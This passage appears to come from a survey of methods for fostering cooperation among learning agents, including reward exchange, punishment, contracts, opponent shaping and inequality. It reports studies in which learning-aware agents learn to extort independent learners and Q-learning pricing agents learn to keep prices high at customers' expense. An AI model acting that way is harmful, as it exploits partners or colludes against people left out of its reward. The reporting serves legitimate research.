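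Multiplying every payoff by 10 leaves the dilemma unchanged, with the same greed, fear and equilibrium, but raises the smallest token to 10. With a token of 1, an agent facing a cooperator gets −8 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. Facing a defector, it gets −29 for cooperating and −20 for defecting. Defection is again the best choice in both cases. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on differences between payoffs.

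A designer could choose a new token after every change, but only by tracking the agents' payoffs. Rewards can drift unintentionally, for instance when a sensor wears out.

### Matching the incentive to the damage

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* replaces the token with a difference between the agents' own rewards. Its method, DRIVE, also has a request and a response after each action:

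- Request: an agent i compares its reward u_i, plus the discounted value of its new situation, with the value it had estimated beforehand. If the result is as good as expected or better, it sends u_i to its neighbours.
- Response: each neighbour j that receives the request replies with Δ_ij = ū_j − u_i, where ū_j is its own average reward so far in the current epoch, a block of ten episodes. The reply is negative if u_i is higher than the neighbour's average.

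The agent then learns from the shaped reward

u_i^DRIVE = u_i − min Δ_ji + min Δ_ij.

The middle term is the lowest reply that agent i gave, and the last term is the lowest reply that it received. Each term is zero if there were no such replies.

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly defects on a cooperator. It sends its reward of 0 to its partner, whose average is −3, and the partner replies with −3. The defector's reward falls from 0 to −3 and the partner's rises from −3 to 0, which swaps the temptation payoff and the sucker's payoff. When both agents keep cooperating or both keep defecting, the replies are zero and the rewards stay the same. An agent facing a cooperator now gets −1 for cooperating and −3 for defecting, and an agent facing a defector gets 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so cooperating is always the better choice. This remains true if all the payoffs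 are multiplied by 10, because the replies grow by the same factor.

A full swap takes repeated defection. If an agent sends a request and receives none, its own reward cancels out of the formula, and it learns from the lowest average among its neighbours. Its first defection against a partner that has been averaging −1 therefore earns it −1, the same as it would have got by cooperating. The penalty then grows as the partner's average falls.

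The proof shows that DRIVE makes cooperation the best choice, but not that learners will converge on it. It also assumes that an exploited agent does worse than it expected and so sends no request. Protection against changing rewards holds only if all agents' rewards are multiplied by the same positive factor and shifted by the same constant within an epoch, so it does not cover a sensor fault that affects one agent alone. In longer games, the agents must also normalise their returns.

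The experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma over 150 rounds, a coin game with two or four agents, and a version of Harvest with twelve agents. In the coin game, an agent that takes another agent's coin gains 1, and the other agent loses 2. Each method had 20 runs of 40,000 episodes. With fixed rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated the most in the coin games and in Harvest, where MATE was slightly ahead.

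The differences became clear when the rewards changed during training. On four separate schedules, the rewards rose steadily to five times their original size, decayed to about 2% of it, started at ten times it and rose in steps, or oscillated. DRIVE's cooperation held up well on the first three. On the oscillating schedule, it dipped when rewards came close to zero, then recovered. MATE, with its token fixed at 1, cooperated less in every case except Harvest with steadily rising rewards.

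The token formula offers an explanation for this exception. The Harvest payoffs below are estimates per step from a two-agent version.

| Game | R | P | T | S | Smallest token | Largest reward multiplier for a token of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin game, two agents | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Harvest, two agents | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.2 | 5 |

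The steady rise ended at a multiplier of five, so a token of 1 would have been large enough in Harvest throughout. The match may be partly luck, since the experiment had twelve agents. The formula also does not explain why MATE did badly when rewards decayed, because a token of 1 was then more than large enough. Tokens much larger than the ordinary rewards may mask them, but the experiments do not settle this.

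LIO also lost cooperation when rewards changed, except in the four-agent coin game. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIO because the experimenters capped its payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma at 3, while an agent whose payoffs are ten times larger needs a payment of more than 10 to cooperate.

DRIVE's main weakness is that it relies on agents taking part honestly. A defector that sends no request receives no reply, so its partner stays at −3 and it keeps its 0, which is better than the −1 it would get by cooperating. A larger group can tolerate some neighbours that don't reply, since one honest reply is enough to penalise a defector, but the defector still has to send the request. Agents that could lie would also have reason to understate their average reward, because a lower reply brings them more compensation.

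In a pair, the defector pays all of the compensation. In a larger group, it loses only the amount of the lowest reply, but every neighbour it exploits is still credited in full. If one defector exploits two partners at −3 each, the total reward rises from −6 to −3, and if these were real payments, somebody would have to supply the extra 3. When agents have different owners, DRIVE removes the temptation to defect but gives them a reason to stay silent.

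### Who pays for punishment?

Punishing defectors can benefit the group but leave the punisher worse off. Suppose that imposing a fine lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and prevents a loss of 0.5 to each of five agents, including the punisher. The group avoids losing 2.5, but the punisher gives up 1 to save itself 0.5, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. An agent that always cooperates in the original game can still free-ride on the others' punishment of defectors.

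In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a rule determines when an agent punishes, rather than the agent's policy. Under this method, called APC, each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of possible actions. The higher the probability, the harsher the punishment. At full strength, the target loses δ and the punisher loses c. An agent starts by punishing every defection it sees, then punishes less often if the target does not respond.

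Tang and colleagues analyse a game in which five agents each decide whether to contribute 1 to a common pool. The pool is tripled and shared equally among all five. A contributor gets back 3/5 of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. An agent that does not contribute receives four punishments and loses δ from each, but none of this goes to the other agents. Contributing is therefore better for an agent if 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

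This condition does not depend on c, the cost of punishing others, because an agent bears that cost whether or not it contributes. In simulations, the cost did matter when fines were small. With δ at 0.2, the agents cooperated fully only if c was at most 0.4. With δ at 0.3 or more, they cooperated fully at every cost tested, up to 1.4.

The design avoids the second-order problem because APC agents cannot learn to stop punishing, even though punishing lowers their own reward. It doesn't solve the problem, since an owner who could turn the rule off would gain by doing so, as long as the other agents kept punishing.

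Tang and colleagues tested APC in a two-agent coin game, a Snowdrift game, a Stag Hunt, and a foraging game with twelve agents. In the Snowdrift game, clearing snow benefits everyone but lowers the reward of the agent that does it. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The scores are total rewards from the environment, excluding fines and the reward agents lose by imposing them.

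| Version of APC | Coin game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained defection detector | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Punishes every detected defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Almost all the benefit came from recognising defection. Adjusting how often to punish made little difference when APC agents trained together, because they soon stopped defecting. But it saved the punisher money against programmed defectors that never changed.

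The detector is limited because it checks for harm to the punishing agent rather than to the group, so it might treat ordinary competition for an apple as defection. Agents can punish only those they can see, and the target cannot refuse the punishment.

Rewarding agents for punishing others is a risky alternative. One of Tang and colleagues' comparison methods gave agents extra reward for enforcing a group norm. In the coin game, these agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

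### Contracts

A contract lets agents agree on payments before they act. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, Christoffersen and colleagues use a contract under which a defector pays its partner 1.5. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent −1. If only one defects, both get −1.5, and if both defect, the payments cancel and each gets −2. Cooperation is now the best choice whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, and no new reward is needed because the agents pay each other.

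One agent proposes a contract, a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on the state and their actions. The contract can include a fee for signing. All the agents then accept or reject it, and if any agent rejects it, they play the original game. If they all accept, they can still choose any action, but the environment makes the transfers automatically, so no agent can break the contract. Outside this model, somebody has to enforce the agreement, as with reward exchange.

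Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts achieves the highest possible total reward. Subgame-perfect means that no agent could gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats. The theorem requires that:

- all agents observe the full state of the game;
- contracts can depend on every state and every agent's action, unless the next state always reveals who deviated;
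- transfers can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step and γ is the discount factor;
- only one agent can make a proposal.

The proof works because the proposer can keep the whole gain from the contract. Without a contract, each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets −2. If both cooperate, their total rises from −4 to −2. The proposer can charge its partner a signing fee of 1. The partner then gets −2, the same as if it had refused, and the proposer gets 0. Since the others get only what they would have had without the contract, the proposer does best by making the total as large as possible.

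This is efficient but hardly fair. Letting several agents propose contracts does not fix the unfairness, because the theorem then fails. An agent may waste reward to improve what it would get by rejecting another agent's contract. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this may reduce total reward.

The experiments used much simpler contracts than the theorem allows. In Clean Up, the proposer chose only the size of a payment, up to 0.2, for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, it chose the size of a fine, up to 10, for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby. The experimenters had already worked out which behaviour to reward or punish, so the agents only had to find the right amount.

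In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts led to the best possible total reward with two, four and eight agents. Clean Up with four or eight agents was harder, probably because the proposer had to judge contracts before the others had learned how to respond to them. Christoffersen and colleagues got better results by first training the agents under random contracts, then keeping their play fixed while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the more complex games, this method nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained on the total reward. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where apples were plentiful enough that selfish training did best.

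### Incentives from a planner

A planner above the agents can set the incentives instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could pay each agent slightly more than 1 for cooperating, which would cost slightly more than 2 per round and raise the agents' total by 2. A fine of slightly more than 1 for defecting creates the same incentive, and the planner neither pays nor collects anything once both agents cooperate.

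The planner may have to learn the right amounts. Tobias Baumann, Thore Graepel and John Shawe-Taylor proposed a way to do this in 2018, called adaptive mechanism design. The planner observes the agents' actions and hands out extra rewards and penalties, which it chooses by anticipating how they will change the agents' next learning step. A LIO agent does the same, but the planner aims to raise the total reward instead of its own. In some matrix games, the agents kept cooperating after the researchers switched the planner off, but in others they needed continuing incentives.

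A planner that anticipates learning steps needs information about how the agents learn. IQ-Flow, which Bengisu Guresti and colleagues published in 2023, does not need this information. It uses records of the agents' behaviour and rewards to estimate which actions are best for each agent and which are best for the group. It then adjusts the incentives until these actions are the same. The planner still needs data from all the agents, and if the agents have different owners, those owners may not want to share it.

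Principal-agent reinforcement learning, named after the principal-agent problem in economics, studies a planner, or principal, that pays for outcomes because it cannot observe actions. Suppose that cleaning costs an agent 1, and that the river is clean 80% of the time if the agent works and 20% of the time if it does not. A payment w for a clean river makes work worthwhile if (0.8 − 0.2)w ≥ 1, so w must be at least 1.67. The principal pays this minimum 80% of the time, or about 1.33 on average, whereas it would need to pay only 1 if it could see the agent working.

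An agent cannot refuse the planner's incentives when they are part of the training code. If the agent's owner can withdraw it, the planner must also leave the owner at least as well off as outside the scheme. The payment for a clean river does this, since the agent earns 0.33 more than its work costs. A fine for a dirty river might not, because even an agent that always works would pay it 20% of the time.

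## Agents that influence how the others learn

Gifts, fines and contracts change what an agent earns for its actions. Agents can also influence one another through ordinary play, because each learns from how the others respond to it. A learning-aware agent takes this into account and may cooperate now so that its partner learns to cooperate later, even though its reward is purely selfish.

The examples here use the Prisoner's Dilemma from the discussion of peer incentives, with 2 added to every payoff so that mutual defection gives 0:

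| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating still lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

### Reciprocity and extortion

When the same two agents play many rounds, reciprocity can sustain cooperation. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of strategies, and according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, later champions were also largely cooperative.

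Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 1 per round, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that always defects earns 2 in the first round and nothing after that. Cooperating is therefore better if γ is above 1/2. But defecting is also the best reply to a partner that always defects, so two learners can still get stuck in mutual defection.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player can use reciprocity to exploit its partner. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, some strategies that look only at the previous round let one player enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. An extortionate strategy secures χ times whatever the partner gains over mutual defection. In the game above, a player can do this by never cooperating after its partner defects, and by cooperating with probability

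(χ + 2) / (2χ + 1)

after its partner cooperates. For χ = 3, this probability is 5/7.

Suppose the partner cooperates in a share y of all rounds. The extortioner then cooperates in a share 5y/7 of all rounds. On average, the partner earns 2 × 5y/7 − y = 3y/7 per round and the extortioner earns 2y − 5y/7 = 9y/7, which is three times as much whatever the partner does. The partner can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more. If it always cooperates, it gets about 0.43 per round and the extortioner gets about 1.29, more than the 1 each would get from mutual cooperation. At χ = 1, the strategy is tit-for-tat and the two players earn the same.

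People give in to this kind of pressure too. In laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people eventually cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. Extortion paid better than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

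Extortion works badly when both players use it. Two players using the strategy above will eventually defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes extortionate strategies as individually powerful but unstable in evolving populations. A partner can also resist extortion by refusing to cooperate. It gives up 3/7 per round but denies the extortioner 9/7, so an extortioner that learns has reason to demand less. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

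### Anticipating a partner's next learning step

Extortion works on a partner that learns, so an agent that can predict its partner's learning should be able to discover such strategies. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called LOLA. A LOLA agent adjusts its policy to do better against the policy its partner will have after one more learning step, rather than against the partner's current policy, as an independent learner does.

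Let θ_1 and θ_2 be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V_1 and V_2 their expected total rewards. Write ∇_1 for the derivative with respect to θ_1, and ∇_2 for the derivative with respect to θ_2. Agent 1 then changes its policy by

Δθ_1 = δ ∇_1V_1 + δη (∇_2V_1)ᵀ ∇_1∇_2V_2,

where δ is its own learning rate and η is its partner's. The first term is ordinary independent learning. The second multiplies the effect of agent 1's policy on its partner's learning step by the effect of that step on agent 1's reward. LIO uses the same chain rule to adjust payments, whereas LOLA adjusts the agent's own behaviour.

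For example, suppose agent 1 returns cooperation with probability p and never cooperates after a defection, while its partner cooperates with probability y. Without discounting, their average rewards per round are

V_1 = (2 − p)y and V_2 = (2p − 1)y.

An independent learner lowers p, because returning cooperation reduces its own reward. LOLA's second term raises p, because a higher p makes cooperating more rewarding for the partner, whose cooperation is worth 2 − p to agent 1. The whole update to p is δ[−y + 2η(2 − p)]. If p and y are both 1/2, this is δ(3η − 1/2), so a LOLA agent learns to reciprocate more if its partner's learning rate η is above 1/6.

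Foerster and colleagues trained agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 50 runs, calculating the derivatives exactly. On the payoff scale used here, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 per round and pairs of independent learners averaged 0.02. The LOLA agents' policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the independent learners. When the agents had to estimate the derivatives from play, the LOLA average fell to 0.83.

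In the two-agent coin game, an agent defects by taking the other agent's coins. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own, while independent learners took coins indiscriminately. These LOLA agents had access to their partner's policy parameters. When LOLA agents had to estimate those parameters from the partner's behaviour instead, the share fell to about 60%.

Access to a partner's parameters is a demanding requirement when agents have different owners, and a LOLA agent also has to know its partner's learning rule. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which extends this research to language models, adds that LOLA's derivatives are noisy and that it accounts for only the immediate effect on the partner's learning.

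Another problem is that when both agents use LOLA, each wrongly treats the other as an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) proposes a correction for this inconsistency and calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to influence the other without adapting in return. A different method, M-FOS, avoids LOLA's short-sightedness by training an agent on its rewards over many of its partner's updates.

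### Learning over many episodes

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) also look many updates ahead, by treating a series of episodes as one long game. The independent learners update their policies after every episode, while the learning-aware agent remembers the whole series and updates only at the end. The other agents' learning is then part of its environment, so influencing that learning becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The learning-aware agent doesn't need to know the others' parameters or learning rules.

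There is a complication, because independent learners usually update on a batch of B games played in parallel. An action affects only its own game until the next update, but after that it affects all B games through what the partner has learned. The new method, COALA-PG, therefore gives each action a credit of

The formula adds two terms, each multiplied by 1/B. The first is the agent's reward in the rest of this episode of this game, and the second is its reward in all later episodes, summed over the B games.

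The M-FOS rule leaves out the first 1/B. With 16 parallel games, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, it gives the current episode 16 times too much weight compared with later ones, so an agent trained this way gives too little weight to what its partner might learn.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each series had 20 episodes of 10 rounds. COALA-PG agents trained only against independent learners learned to extort them by steering them towards cooperation, then exploiting them near the end of the series. Meulemans and colleagues also trained four learning-aware agents in a mixed pool, where each opponent was an independent learner with probability 0.75 and another learning-aware agent otherwise. The agents had to infer from play which kind they were facing. With COALA-PG, they learned to cooperate with one another and extort the independent learners, whereas learning-aware agents trained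 with M-FOS defected against one another.

The other task was CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Clean Up on a grid of 20 squares. Apples stop growing once there are three patches of dirt, and an agent can freeze its opponent for five steps. Compared with agents trained with the earlier methods, COALA-PG agents in the mixed pool shared the cleaning more evenly, froze each other less and collected more apples. COALA-PG agents that trained only with independent learners got those learners to do more of the cleaning.

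### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

It is odd that agents that learn to extort should end up cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues studied this in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where they could calculate rewards exactly. They found that:

- A learning-aware agent learns to extort independent learners, even if it starts by always defecting.
- If two such extortioners then train against each other, both become cooperative.
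- Agents trained in a mixed pool also learn to cooperate, but a pool of learning-aware agents alone remains stuck in mutual defection.

Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold for reciprocity, which is 1/2 in this game, helps explain the second result. The extortioner in the example has a reciprocity of 5/7, which is above the threshold. Two such players would soon fall into mutual defection if their policies stayed fixed, but each rewards the other for cooperating more, so learning moves both towards cooperation.

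This pressure alone would not maintain reciprocity, since an agent facing a reciprocator can also gain by forgiving defections. Agents have a reason to keep reciprocating when the pool includes independent learners, because rewarding these learners for cooperating can teach them to cooperate. If the pool has only learning-aware agents, they no longer see anyone learn during a series, so they don't learn from experience that rewarding cooperation would change a partner's behaviour.

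Always defecting is therefore not an equilibrium in the mixed pool. Tit-for-tat isn't one either, because an agent can influence independent learners faster with a slightly different policy. The policies that replace it still cooperate fully with one another.

The same account explains why LOLA works and when it fails. A LOLA agent models its partner as an independent learner that starts from the partner's actual policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the modeled partner still behaves much like the real one, which is itself an extortioner, so the agent learns both to influence a learner and to cope with an extortioner. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA agents look 20 steps ahead, the modeled partner changed too much to resemble the real one, and both agents tried to extort each other and received low rewards. Adding more of the ordinary learning term improved their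 rewards.

### Adapting within an episode

Independent learners that update after every episode are awkward to include in a training pool. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, replace them with agents that adapt during a game without changing their parameters. These agents are sequence models, neural networks that choose each action based on the whole history of the game so far. If such a network trains against enough varied opponents, it can learn to recognise how its opponent plays and respond accordingly, an ability called in-context learning.

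Each game was a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. Each fixed opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents did not know which kind of opponent they had.

Most of these fixed opponents do not reward cooperation. If an opponent looked only at its partner's last move and had random probabilities p and q, its reciprocity p − q would exceed 1/2 just one time in eight. Agents therefore mainly learn from the fixed opponents to identify whom they are playing.

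Weis and colleagues trained agents with either A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, or Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). In PPI, a network learns to predict the course of a game, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions that lead to higher reward. Agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with one another under both methods.

Without the fixed opponents in training, the learning agents ended up defecting. They also defected if told at the start who their opponent was. They then had no need to work out the opponent's policy during play, so the other agent had little to influence.

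The first of these tests is harder to interpret for PPI than for A2C. PPI networks were pretrained on 200,000 games between random fixed opponents. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents, they also replaced those games with purely random sequences of actions. PPI's failure could therefore come partly from the change in pretraining data. A2C had no such pretraining and failed as well.

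Weis and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism step by step. An agent trained only against fixed opponents quickly found the best response to each one. When they froze this agent's parameters and trained a second agent against it, the second learned to extort the first. The extortioner earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C, compared with the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. When two extortioners trained against each other, the PPI agents became cooperative. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later collapsed into mutual defection.

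Agents can learn how a partner behaves and still not cooperate. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents of a different design learned that their partner was cooperative, but those that put little weight on the partner's outcome still mostly defected. Knowing that a partner cooperates is as useful for exploiting it as for cooperating with it. According to Weis and colleagues, cooperation also requires a partner that adapts and puts pressure on the agent in return.

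The evidence for this mechanism is still narrow. The two studies share several authors, and there seems to be no independent replication. Weis and colleagues tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, with small networks and one kind of fixed opponent. Their results show that some variety among opponents matters, but not how much or what kind a designer would need in a more complex environment.

### Who gains when only one agent is learning-aware?

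Foerster and colleagues compared pairs of agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. These are their average rewards per round, again with 2 added:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA agent and independent learner | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Two LOLA agents | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When one of two independent learners switches to LOLA, both agents gain, although the LOLA agent gains more. The other learner can then gain further by switching too. An agent that assumed its partner used LOLA, and anticipated this in its own learning, did not benefit. It earned 0.83, while its LOLA partner earned 0.86. Foerster and colleagues caution that an opponent that searched more widely for ways to exploit LOLA might succeed.

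The independent learners in CleanUp-lite also earned more alongside COALA-PG agents than alongside agents trained with the earlier methods, although they did more of the cleaning than their COALA-PG partners.

Whether the influenced agent is better off depends on what would have happened otherwise. A partner that gives in to the extortioner in the example gets 0.43, more than the 0 from mutual defection but much less than the 1 from mutual cooperation. A designer who looked only at social welfare would see a total of 1.71 out of a possible 2 and might miss that one agent gets three-quarters of that total.

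### Larger groups and single encounters

The experiments with LOLA, COALA-PG and sequence models all used two-player games. In a larger group, an agent has less influence over the others, as *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* points out. The agent also cannot easily reward one of the others without rewarding the rest.

In the five-agent pool game from the discussion of punishment, a contributor loses 0.4 and each of the others gains 0.6. Suppose one agent reciprocates by contributing in proportion to how many of the other four contributed. If one more of them contributes, the reciprocator raises its own contribution by 1/4, which returns only 0.15 to the new contributor. A single learning-aware agent therefore could not make contributing worthwhile by reciprocating in this way. It would take three reciprocators, which together return at least 0.45.

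One method intended for more than two agents is Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues developed. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* gives the formula. An action's advantage for an agent is how much better it is for that agent than its usual play. Agent i learns from its own advantage plus

βγ × Σ_j (agent i's discounted past advantages) × (agent j's advantage now),

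where the sum runs over the other agents and β sets the strength of the effect. If recent play has gone better than expected for agent i, it learns to favour actions that help the others. If play has gone worse, it learns to favour actions that hurt them. This builds reciprocity into the learning rule, but all the others share the credit or blame, whoever was responsible.

In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 cannot change the direction in which its partner learns, because the partner's reward falls by 1 if it cooperates, whatever agent 1 does. The second term in LOLA's update is then exactly zero. Playing many one-round games doesn't help if the partner treats each as a separate episode, because it never connects its cooperation in one game with agent 1's response in the next. Even in a long game against tit-for-tat, a partner with a discount factor below 1/2 gives later rewards too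 little weight to learn to cooperate.

Cooperation can also break down when both agents know how long the game will last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Weis and colleagues used games of exactly 100 rounds and argue that their small networks treat these as if they had no end. More capable agents might count the rounds. The COALA-PG agents similarly exploited independent learners towards the end of each series.

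## Unequal agents and people left out of the reward

Most of the experiments above used agents with the same stakes and abilities, and counted only the agents' own rewards. A scheme that produces steady cooperation in such experiments can still go wrong when one agent has more to lose than the others, or when the cooperation harms people whose interests aren't part of any agent's reward.

### When one player has more to lose

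Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied reciprocity between players with different resources and skills. In each round, player i receives an endowment e_i, which is like a regular income, and puts a fraction x_i of it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r_i for each token from player i, called that player's productivity, and all n players share it equally. Player i's payoff is

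u_i = (1/n) Σ_j r_j e_j x_j + (1 − x_i) e_i.

Every r_i is between 1 and n, so a contributed token raises the group's total but returns less than one token to the contributor. After each round, another follows with probability δ.

Full contribution by everyone can be an equilibrium only if the players would punish anyone who stopped. The harshest punishment is a strategy called Grim, which contributes everything until somebody fails to, and nothing after that. Hauser and colleagues proved that full cooperation is possible exactly when Grim is an equilibrium, which requires for every player with an endowment that

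δ Σ_{j≠i} r_j e_j ≥ (n − r_i) e_i.

The left side is what the player would lose if the others stopped contributing, and the right side is what it saves by keeping its own endowment now. A rich player with poor partners saves a lot and has little to lose. If one player owns nearly everything, cooperation is impossible however long the game lasts.

Equal endowments make cooperation easiest when all players are equally productive, but they can prevent it when productivities differ. With three players whose productivities are 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1, full cooperation under equal endowments requires δ to be at least 0.43. At δ = 0.3, it is possible only if the endowments are unequal. The least productive player gets the least back from its own contribution, so it is the most tempted to defect. Giving it a smaller endowment reduces what it can save by defecting and lets the others punish it more severely.

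Hauser and colleagues tested this with 436 people recruited online, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds and kept the same roles throughout. The last two columns of the table follow from the formulas above.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Smallest δ for full cooperation | Payoff to each player if both contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 80 |
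| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 80 |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 80 |
| Aligned: the more productive player is richer | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 87.5 |
| Misaligned: the more productive player is poorer | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | none | 72.5 |

Pairs in the aligned treatment produced the largest gains. Cooperation also prevailed under full equality and under unequal productivities. Cooperation broke down in the misaligned treatment because the richer players contributed a much smaller share of what they had. They often only matched their partner's 25 tokens, which was a third of their own endowment.

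Simulated players showed the same pattern. Each repeatedly compared its strategy with a random alternative and tended to switch if the alternative had a higher payoff. They learn much more simply than the neural networks in Clean Up or Harvest, but the condition on δ does not depend on how the players learn.

A designer can often decide which agent gets the larger budget or the most robots, and so can use unequal endowments to support cooperation. But the designer has to know how productive each agent is, and Hauser and colleagues warn that too much inequality always harms cooperation.

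### When the largest total leaves one agent worse off

The misaligned pair also shows that a designer who maximises the sum of rewards can leave one player worse off. If nobody contributes, the players keep 25 and 75. If both contribute everything, the total rises from 100 to 145, but the richer player's payoff falls from 75 to 72.5 in every round. If the players swapped roles after each round, each would average 72.5 with cooperation and 50 without it, so both would gain from cooperating.

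Reward exchange does not fix this. Each token the richer player contributes lowers its own reward by 0.35 and raises its partner's by 0.65, so contributing becomes its best choice once both players keep less than 0.65 of their own reward. But when both contribute everything, they earn the same amount, so the exchange makes no net transfer and the richer player still ends up with 72.5. A team reward has the same result.

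If one designer owns both agents, this hardly matters, because a total of 145 is better than 100. If the agents have different owners, the richer player's owner does better by withdrawing, and the total falls back to 100. The table compares several ways to prevent the withdrawal. In each case, the poorer player contributes everything.

| Rule | Richer player contributes | Poorer player gets | Richer player gets | Total |
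|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 75 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 145 |
| Largest total that leaves neither worse off | 67.9 | 67.9 | 75 | 142.9 |
| Largest product of the two players' gains | 34.9 | 46.4 | 86.5 | 133 |
| Largest total, with a payment of 25 to the richer player | 75 | 47.5 | 97.5 | 145 |

Under the second rule, the richer player does equally well by staying or leaving. The third rule, the mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule, gives both players a gain but lowers the total by 12. With payments, the players can keep the full total and split the gain of 45 equally.

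Contracts offer some protection here because any agent can refuse to sign, but that protection is minimal. In the contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues studied, the proposer could keep the whole gain, which would leave the richer player with the 75 it started with.

Agents can also differ in how well they learn. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of experiments with pricing programs, describes a test in which a deep Q-network exploited a slower-learning ordinary Q-learner instead of cooperating with it. The failure to cooperate may have been good for everyone else, since the two programs were competing sellers.

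### Sellers that cooperate against their customers

Two sellers that both keep their prices high are cooperating in the sense used so far. Either could win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs learn to keep prices high without being told to and without communicating.

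In the main experiment, two firms each sold one product, and a Q-learning agent set each firm's price to maximise that firm's profit. Both agents chose at the same time from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price (the equilibrium of a single round) to just above the monopoly price (which maximises the firms' joint profit). Each agent saw the two prices from the previous period, so it had 225 possible states. The agents began by choosing at random and explored less over time. A session ended when neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods, and there were 1,000 sessions for every combination of learning rate and exploration rate.

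Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the profit at the competitive price and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. The average gain was between 70% and 90% at every combination of the two rates. It was lower with three or four firms but still substantial. Less patient agents also colluded less. When the discount factor was 0.35, the gain was only 16%.

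None of these numbers includes the customers. In a replication with 1,024 pairs of agents, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, report an average price of about 1.775, compared with a competitive price of 1.473 and a production cost of 1. The standard welfare formula for this model of demand gives a rough idea of who gains and who loses if both firms charge that price:

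| | Competitive price | Learned price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' profits | 0.45 | 0.64 | +0.20 |
| Customers' benefit beyond what they pay | 0.72 | 0.44 | −0.27 |
| Total | 1.16 | 1.09 | −0.07 |

Social welfare falls when the customers are included, but a designer who defined it as the sum of the agents' rewards would see a 44% increase and conclude that the agents had solved their dilemma.

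### Do the agents punish price cuts?

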